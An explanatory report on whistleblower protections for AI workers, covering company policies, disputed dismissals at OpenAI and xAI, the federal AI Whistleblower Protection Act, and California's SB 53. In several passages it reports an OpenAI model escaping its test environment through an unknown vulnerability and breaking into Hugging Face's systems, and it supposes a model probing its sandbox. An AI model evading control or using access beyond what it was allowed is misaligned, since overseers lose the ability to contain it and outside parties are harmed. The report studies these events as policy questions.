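AIWI praised Anthropic for acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, because SB 53's requirements took effect about two weeks later.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI, which had been asking companies to do so since July 2025. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. xAI said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a policy, but did not make it public.

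The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored the companies in November 2025, before Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision. Individual scores in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) run up to 10.

| Company | Published by late January 2026 | Average score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (including DeepMind) | No full policy | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | Full policy, revised in 2026 | 4.8 |
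| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 |
| Meta | No full policy | 2.2 |
| xAI | No full policy | 1.0 |

The top companies' overall scores were nearly tied, but their scores in individual categories differed widely. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible but 3 for the range of people it protects, while Anthropic scored 0 for accessibility and 10 for coverage. Google scored 2 for accessibility and 10 for coverage. The scores also rest partly on what companies told the Future of Life Institute about documents that outsiders could not read. According to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic described its protections in a survey before it had published any policy. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what the companies say they promise, but they are a poor guide to how the companies treat someone who relies on those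 promises.

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and others finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers go to their employer first, and an employer can hardly punish a confidential tip it never hears about, so this figure is not the chance that an internal report will lead to retaliation. But the law can increase the risk of reporting only internally. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation rules do not protect a person who reports securities fraud only inside the company, so an employee who followed company policy and went no further could lose protection they would have had by also reporting to the SEC.

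### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and had raised concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firing.

OpenAI's explanation was that Beiermeister had sexually discriminated against a male employee, and it said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," Beiermeister told the Journal, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

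The company dismissed her within weeks of her objections, which is a reason to look closely at the dismissal, but the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. Senior policy staff object to product plans as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. Landymore also reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that she had just been on a leave of absence, so the date of the dismissal may show little about when the company decided to dismiss her.

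The evidence that could settle the matter is private. It would include the discrimination complaint, any investigation of it, the messages between the executives who made the decision, and OpenAI's treatment of other people accused of similar conduct. An employer has legal and ethical reasons not to publish an employee's complaint, whether the complaint is genuine or a pretext. Journalists and readers can't compel OpenAI to release this evidence, but a court could order the company to produce the documents and its executives to testify under oath.

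Even the full file might not give a simple answer. A company can receive a genuine complaint about an employee and still punish them more severely because they have become inconvenient. An executive can also be right about a product and guilty of unrelated misconduct. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that almost no one could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to the remaining staff. If OpenAI had not retaliated, it could hardly prove that to the public either.

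If it was retaliation, Beiermeister would still need a law that covered her reports. California's general whistleblower statute does not cover disagreement with a product launch, but it might cover a warning that the product would break a child-protection law.

### Other disputed departures

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, described his dismissal on a podcast in June 2024. He said he had written a memo about weak protection against espionage, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and then received an official warning from the company. When OpenAI later fired him, it said he had leaked information by sending a planning document to outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of the security memo. This is only his account,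 though thezvi had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week later. If it is accurate, it helps to explain why the letter asked for an anonymous route to the board.

A former xAI engineer has since sued the company in a California court, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The filing does not prove his claims, but the lawsuit gives both sides a chance to obtain and test the evidence.

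The largest dispute began on October 1, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine how its model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

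The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept superiors informed. They said Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and had reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three denied leaking to the press.

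Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. The company did not confirm this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. As in Beiermeister's case, the two accounts conflict, and the documents that might show which is correct are inside the company.

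Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, co-wrote an article on the dismissals, and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treated them as evidence of the dangers of self-regulation. Korbak and Balesni, however, described their contacts with outsiders not as whistleblowing but as ordinary work that OpenAI had encouraged until it fired them. Bullock did not judge whether the company had acted fairly, but knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety organisation.

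The 2024 letter asked companies to let employees raise concerns with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", which describes METR well. But it also made an exception for trade secrets, and Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the October case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company that had adopted the letter's principles could therefore still have disputed whether they covered these disclosures. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

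## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers a federal right to challenge retaliation, which employers could not take away by changing company policy. Chuck Grassley introduced it in the Senate as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025. The original co-sponsors were two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and three Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). A fourth Democrat has since joined, according to the party count in FYI's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*.

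Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House on the same day. The two bills have the same operative wording. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists eight House sponsors, two of them Republicans. Each bill went to a committee, and the trackers record no further action on either. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

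### The two things a worker may report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let a person, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Technology counts as emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy at least matches the state of the art at the time of the lapse. An engineer who discovers that an outsider could copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the company's best model could report this before any theft. The same lapse would probably not count if competitors had long overtaken the model. As he described it, Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak protection against espionage seems to fit the definition.

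An AI violation can be a breach of a federal law or rule, if the breach relates to AI or happens while someone is developing, deploying or using it. The bill covers far more than the companies that train frontier models. It sets no threshold of computing power or revenue, and its definition of an employer includes practically any business that pays someone for work. For example, a bank employee could report the bank for using machine learning to reject loan applicants in breach of federal discrimination law. The bill exempts common commercial products that contain AI, and Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the bill's own examples, a word processor and a map navigation system.

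The bill does not cover breaches of state law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that states have been passing AI laws faster than Congress, so a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules might not be protected by the federal statute. Luskin wanted the bill to cover breaches of a company's internal safety protocols too, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o. Under the text as introduced, an employee with that complaint would have to connect it to a federal law or to a danger.

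The bill's other ground for an AI violation is any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This clause would help someone who sees a dangerous model but no clear crime. Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about federal employees, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The tester in Bullock and Arnold's example feared that cyberattacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, which is far below the threshold in California's SB 53 but could well qualify under this bill.

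The bill protects a report that someone failed to respond appropriately to a danger, whereas the law for federal employees protects a report of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues call this added requirement unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a worker would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that "appropriate" has no settled meaning. An employer could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic.

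The bill also protects a worker who reasonably believes the conduct is a violation, which makes the burden somewhat lighter. The worker would need good reasons on both points, but not proof.

Timing looks like the more serious problem. If a tester finds a dangerous capability and tells a supervisor the same day, nobody has had time to respond to the danger. Read literally, the bill might not cover that first warning, although it would cover a complaint a month later that the company had done nothing. A judge might well reject such a perverse reading, but a worker deciding whether to speak up cannot count on that.

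### Who may report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. The Senate text of May 2025 already names independent contractors, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the version in the defence bill strengthened the proposal by extending it to contractors, but that cannot be much of a change from the 2025 texts. The analysis that the same three people published with Gitau a month earlier describes the introduced bill correctly.

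But an independent contractor is someone the company itself pays. A researcher who tests a developer's models for an outside organisation is employed by that organisation, which could not punish the researcher for a report. The developer apparently could, since it is not the researcher's employer.

Definitions like this have defeated many claims before. Grassley and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, wrote the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under it, many because the worker was at a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

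The bill protects workers who report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects workers who report internally to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate or address the misconduct. An employee who reported only internally would therefore be protected, unlike under the Dodd-Frank Act. The bill extends the same protection to people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

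Unlike California's general statute, Grassley's bill does not expressly protect employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, or those the company suspects are about to report. If a company learned that an engineer had an appointment with congressional staff and fired the engineer the day before, it could argue that the engineer had not yet reported anything. An engineer who had already raised the problem with a supervisor would be safer, because the bill also protects reports to supervisors.

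The bill's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside safety organisations. In a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's communications with METR, the communications would therefore probably not count as protected reports under the bill. Bullock and Arnold wrote that "for better or worse" the bill leaves out disclosures to the media and to watchdog groups. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for people who go public when reporting elsewhere first has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal is close to what the signatories of the 2024 letter asked companies to promise, but with conditions that a court could apply.

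### A complaint from start to finish

If the company fired the tester for telling a congressional committee about the test results, the tester would have to complain to the Department of Labor before going to court. The bill borrows this procedure from the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, which protects airline workers who report safety violations.

| Step | Time allowed |
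|---|---|
| Worker files a complaint with the Labor Department | 90 days from the retaliation |
| Department investigates and announces its findings | 60 days from the complaint |
| Either side objects and asks for a hearing | 30 days from the findings |
| Department issues a final order | 120 days from the end of the hearing |
| Losing side appeals to a federal court of appeals | 60 days from the final order |
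| Worker may sue in federal district court instead | If there is no final decision 180 days after the complaint |

The bill sets no deadline for the first step, a complaint to the Department, so the 90 days in the aviation law appear to apply. A worker could easily overlook this because the bill's deadlines for a lawsuit are much longer. The worker has six years from the retaliation or three years from when they knew, or should have known, the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean whichever of the first two dates is later, the only reading that gives the ten-year limit any purpose. But a worker can sue only after complaining to the Department. A former employee who discovers a year later that the company has been blacklisting them may still have time to sue but have missed the deadline to complain.

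The Department must tell the employer what the worker alleges and the substance of the evidence, so a tester who had confidentially tipped off the committee would have to give up that secrecy. If the investigators find reasonable cause to believe the worker, they order the employer to reinstate the worker, and the employer must comply even while it objects. An employer that defeats a frivolous or bad-faith complaint can recover at most $1,000 in lawyers' fees.

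A contested case could easily outlast the 180 days. If the Department and the parties used all the time the procedure allows, the findings, objections and final order would take 210 days, even with a one-day hearing that began at once. Many workers could therefore move to federal court, unless they had caused the delay in bad faith, and either side could have a jury there. An employer could not use an arbitration clause to send the dispute to a private decision-maker instead. Under the bill, no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the worker's rights, expressly including agreements to arbitrate or mediate first.

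### What the worker has to prove

The tester would have to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The company could then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. That standard is well above the ordinary civil test, which is whether a claim is more likely than not to be true.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the same pair of burdens in a case about securities research. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports to customers were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a strong performance review, then recommended removing him from his post, and UBS fired him.

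Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which takes its burdens of proof from the aviation law, and a jury found in his favour. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like animosity towards him for reporting.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and sent the case back. The justices held that an employer retaliates if it treats a worker worse because of a protected report, whether or not it acted out of hostility. UBS had argued that innocent employers would be held liable for legitimate personnel decisions. The Court answered that such employers can defend themselves by showing that they would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing. It accepted that this test protects employers less than some others, but said that Congress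 had chosen it deliberately.

*Murray* interprets Sarbanes-Oxley, but Grassley's bill forbids almost the same punishments in almost the same words, so courts would probably read it the same way. These burdens of proof would matter most where the two sides dispute the reason for a dismissal, as Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI do. An employee in that position who had made a protected report would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. The employee would not have to prove that the company's stated reason was false.

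The bill expressly applies these burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department, but its provisions on lawsuits cover only the jury and the time limits. A judge would probably apply the same burdens in court, since the lawsuit continues the same claim, but the drafters could settle the question by adding a sentence.

### What the worker could recover

A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. If the worker earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, the lost salary would be $450,000 and the company would owe $900,000 in back pay before interest. If the worker had taken another job in the meantime, the company would no doubt ask the court to subtract those earnings before doubling.

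This is a lot of money for one person but very little for a large AI developer. Gitau and colleagues observe that the bill contains no separate fine, so the company would pay only what the worker recovers. They propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million per violation, more than 50 times the tester's doubled pay. The bill also doesn't offer whistleblowers cash awards. According to Luskin, Congress usually creates such awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

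The calculation also leaves out equity, which is often worth more to AI workers than their salaries. Suppose the tester lost $900,000 in equity that would have vested during the same 18 months. If a court treated the equity as back pay, it would be doubled too, and the total would rise to $2.7 million. If the court treated it as an ordinary loss, compensated once, the total would be $1.8 million. If the court found shares in a private company too speculative to value, the total would stay at $900,000.

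The bill does not mention equity, and Sayidali and colleagues think a court could rule either way. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

A worker would have a better claim if the company took back vested equity, because the worker had already earned it. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, so a clawback to punish a protected report looks like a violation even if the amount owed is open to dispute. It would be harder to hold a company to account for shutting a former employee out of tender offers, because the employee would still own the units and the court would have to estimate the loss from a missed sale.

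Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the Act that expressly lists equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. That sentence would have covered the threat Daniel Kokotajlo faced when he left OpenAI, but it would need a few more words to cover tender offers.

### The model that reached Hugging Face

Sayidali and colleagues used the Hugging Face incident of 2026 to show why the danger clause matters. OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Suppose an employee had foreseen the risk and warned a federal agency beforehand, and the company had fired the employee for it.

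The warning would probably not count as a report of a security vulnerability. That definition requires a lapse that could let a person acquire the technology, and a model that gets out of its test environment has not necessarily come into anyone's possession. The employee also could not easily point to a breach of federal law. Breaking into another company's computers can be a federal crime, but it is doubtful that a company commits that crime if its model breaks in without anyone intending it. Nothing had happened yet, moreover, when the employee gave the warning.

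That leaves the clause on dangers. The employee could not have named the vulnerability, since it was unknown. A general warning that capable models might one day escape from tests would look like the "highly speculative future harms" that Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to leave out. It would be far more specific to warn that this model had been probing the limits of its environment, and that the environment had a route to the internet.

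The employee would also need reason to believe that the company had responded badly, for example because managers heard the concern and decided to run the evaluation unchanged. An employee who wrote to a supervisor and waited for an answer would have a much stronger case than one who went straight to the agency. This is awkward when the danger is a test due to start the next morning.

### Trade secrets

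Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, had seen no substantial industry pushback against it by June 2025. They raised one objection themselves, that a whistleblower law with too broad a scope could let disgruntled employees steal from a former employer and give its technical secrets to competitors.

The bill guards against misuse mainly by limiting who can receive a report. It protects workers who report to the government or to someone inside the company, so an engineer who sent a model's weights to a rival, or test results to a newspaper, would have no protection. The danger must also be substantial and specific, which makes it harder to use the bill to pursue a grudge. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who broke into a colleague's files to gather evidence could lose its protection. The clause on security vulnerabilities also serves the companies' interest, because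 it encourages staff to report weaknesses that could let someone steal company secrets.

Companies could still object that the bill allows any member of Congress to receive a report but does not say how congressional offices must handle confidential material. The omission is real but modest compared with the risk of disclosure to a competitor.

Grassley's bill protects workers only for "lawful" acts, and disclosing a trade secret may not be one. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reporting suspected violations of law, and the bill does not extend that immunity to reports of dangers that break no law. If the tester gave an agency secret test results about a model that broke no law, the company might sue over the trade secrets and also argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The bar on waivers would not help, because trade-secret law does not depend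 on a contract. A court might decide that Congress did not mean to invite a report and then let the employer sue over it. Until a court did so, the tester's lawyer would probably advise describing the danger without the technical details, which would make the warning less useful to the agency.

### Three gaps

Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but identify three gaps in it, including the uncertainty over equity.

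The bill also does little for workers who have not yet reported anything. A company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a worker who had made a protected report, but it would face no penalty for writing the agreement and letting employees believe it binds them. Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can punish a company for the contract alone, and one of its cases in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to take the same approach to AI.

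Gitau and colleagues call the changes they propose modest, but this one would take more than an added sentence in the bill. The SEC enforces its own rule, whereas the bill relies on workers to bring complaints, so Congress would also have to give an agency the power to inspect contracts and impose fines. The Labor Department is the obvious candidate, since it would already handle the complaints and Gitau and colleagues would have it assess their proposed penalty.

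The remaining gap concerns people whom no AI company pays. Developers rely on outside researchers to attack their models and find weaknesses, which is called red teaming. Many are unpaid academics who depend on access that the company controls. If one of them reported an alarming result to the government, the company could close their account, and the bill would offer no remedy. The SEC, by contrast, has paid awards to outsiders for years.

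Legislators would have to separate retaliation from ordinary enforcement here, since a company may have good reason to cut off a researcher who breaks its terms of service. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone whose written agreement with the company gives them access to a non-public system or related safety information. A court could use that agreement to judge whether the researcher had broken the terms or the company had used them as an excuse to retaliate. The proposal would cover invited testers and the staff of evaluation organisations, but not an independent researcher who has no such agreement and finds a danger in a publicly available model.

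## State provisions in California, New York and Illinois

While Grassley's bill was in committee, three states passed AI safety laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, each with a whistleblower clause written for AI developers. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, but the state's general labour law already protects more AI workers than California's clause does and covers more of the warnings they might give.

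### How SB 53 grew out of a vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's bills. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a very large model and to be able to shut it down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new state board would have overseen these duties, according to Bennett's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

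SB 1047's whistleblower clause was a small part of the bill but broad in scope. It would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm, even before any harm had occurred, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom that investigated the bill's history. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after pressure from 165 opponents on the industry's side. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on better evidence about AI systems and appointed a group of experts to advise him.

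Wiener then brought back the whistleblower protections without the safety rules. When a Senate committee approved SB 53 in March 2025, the bill combined protection for AI workers with a public computing platform for researchers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025). Martin Casado and Dean Ball had welcomed this slim bill. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for it. The bill also included the computing platform, but the vote is still good evidence that whistleblower protection could win bipartisan support when it came without new safety rules.

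On July 9, Wiener announced amendments, drawing on the experts' report, that would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, applauded the change. Other supporters of the bill included TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

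Opponents objected strongly to early drafts of the whistleblower clause in letters obtained by the Public Press. In September, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists only two sponsors, both Democrats, but *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes the final vote as bipartisan. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

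### What the enacted clause protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown since, as companies have trained bigger models.

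The Act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") when they report a danger, even one that breaks no law. Other employees rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which protects only reports of violations.

It is unclear exactly which employees are covered. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to loss of property, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could count anyone who works on information security. A court could also read the definition narrowly and include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Unlike Grassley's bill, the clause does not mention former employees.

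A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

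The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face evaded control, but an employee who had warned of that in advance would still have needed reason to expect harm above the threshold.

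These conditions exclude some serious dangers. A model that seemed likely to kill hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify, because no single incident would pass the threshold. A cyberattack directed by a human would not qualify either, however large. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

A covered employee may report the danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They do not have to tell the company first. The Act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress, who may receive reports under Grassley's bill. The Act does not protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

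Developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not lawfully stop a departing safety researcher from warning the Attorney General, but it could still forbid public criticism.

Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice in the workplace at all times, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and make sure each employee acknowledges it.

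Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. A company that worked out who sent an honest but poorly founded report could therefore punish that person without breaching the retaliation clause. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often identify the author, especially if they open the channel only to a small group, and the Act does not explicitly forbid them to try.

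If an employee sues, SB 53 sets nearly the same burdens of proof as Grassley's bill, and the developer bears the heavier one. A court can award lawyers' fees to a successful plaintiff. It can also temporarily order the developer to stop retaliating, and when deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal.

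It is less clear how much money the employee could win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the Act for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts further litigation over the available relief. The Institute for Law & AI expects a whistleblower to be entitled to damages. The Act adds its remedies to those in other state laws, which supports the Institute's reading, but an employee would have to claim damages under those other laws. The state's penalty for retaliation remains at most $10,000, while a large developer that breaks the Act's transparency rules can owe up to $1 million per violation.

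From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about reports from covered employees. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee makes a protected report of a danger and the company has broken no law.

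### Who narrowed the bill

Bennett's July analysis describes a clause that protected employees in general, not only those in safety roles, and extended to contractors. The clause also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors of catastrophic risk from going to the authorities. Between September 2 and September 5, lawmakers replaced dozens of lines with language that restricted access to the protections, according to the Public Press. The final bill left out contractors, board members and most employees. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly, describes the text as amended on September 5.

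Changes made after July both broadened and narrowed the clause. The threshold fell from more than 100 people to 50, which made it easier to meet. But the July bill counted harm from a connected scheme or course of conduct, while the final Act requires a single incident. The July bill also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack, an important difference because criminals are likely to direct many AI-assisted attacks themselves.

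Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protections unfairly against the companies. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Gandhi's account is good evidence that companies wanted a narrower clause, since Encode co-sponsored the bill and had no obvious reason to invent the pressure, but it does not show which company, if any, asked for the final wording. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

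Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson declined to name the people involved. Wiener defended the Act more generally as a "light touch" law that balanced public safety against innovation, and said he had based it on the experts' report. That report had recommended protecting contractors as well as employees, so his defence does not explain why the Act leaves out contractors. He also called it the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that break no law, but New York had such a law by 2022.

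The narrower definition disappointed some early supporters. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, found it concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict whether the damage would be great enough to qualify for protection.

The enacted text does not support the Public Press's stronger claim that the Act generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. An employee may report a danger, and needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the clause covers and which incidents companies must report. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether employees could report before the harm, he answered, "I think it would be before or after", which matches the text. Rosenberg overstated the burden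 of proof, but was right that few people could estimate casualties from a new kind of accident with much confidence.

### An evaluator, a sales engineer and a contractor

Suppose a safety evaluator at a frontier developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent. The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee, and an attack with the nerve agent could plausibly injure more than 50 people. SB 53 would protect the evaluator's report to the Attorney General even if the company had broken no law.

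The tester in Bullock and Arnold's example would have more difficulty. The tester's model carries out cyberattacks after someone bypasses its safeguards, so a company could argue that a human is directing the attacks. If a court agreed, the danger would fall outside the clause even if it threatened thousands of people.

But the company in that example also misdescribed its test results. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks and may not misstate whether they do. If the company had promised in its framework to fix such weaknesses before release, the tester could report a breach of the Act without having to predict how many people might die.

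Now suppose a sales engineer, while setting up the model for a customer, sees it give the nerve-agent instructions. Managing such risks is not part of the engineer's job, so the clause on dangers probably does not apply. California's general statute does not protect the engineer for reporting only that the model is dangerous, but it would protect a report to any government agency that the company had made a false statement about the risk or ignored its own framework, because both are now violations of state law.

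The transparency rules that Wiener added in July therefore help employees whom the September amendments excluded. Before SB 53, a company could usually break a voluntary safety promise without breaking the law. A large developer that does so now commits a violation that any employee can report. But the sales engineer may never have read the framework or seen the test results, and would need to connect the danger to a particular rule the company broke.

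A freelance tester who found the same problem would have less protection than either employee, because neither SB 53 nor the general statute covers contractors, whether they report a danger or a violation. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue they are really employees. A specialist hired for a few weeks of testing could hardly make that argument.

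### New York's missing clause and its general law

The RAISE Act lost a whistleblower clause before it became law. The bill Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in March 2025 protected employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have let them report a substantial risk of "critical harm" to the developer or the state's Attorney General, even if the developer was obeying the law. The harm had to be the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer that retaliated could have owed the worker up to $10,000.

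The clause also appeared in an amended version of the bill that the New York State Senate printed, but not in the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws but not in New York's. The Public Press reported that New York would rely on its existing law instead.

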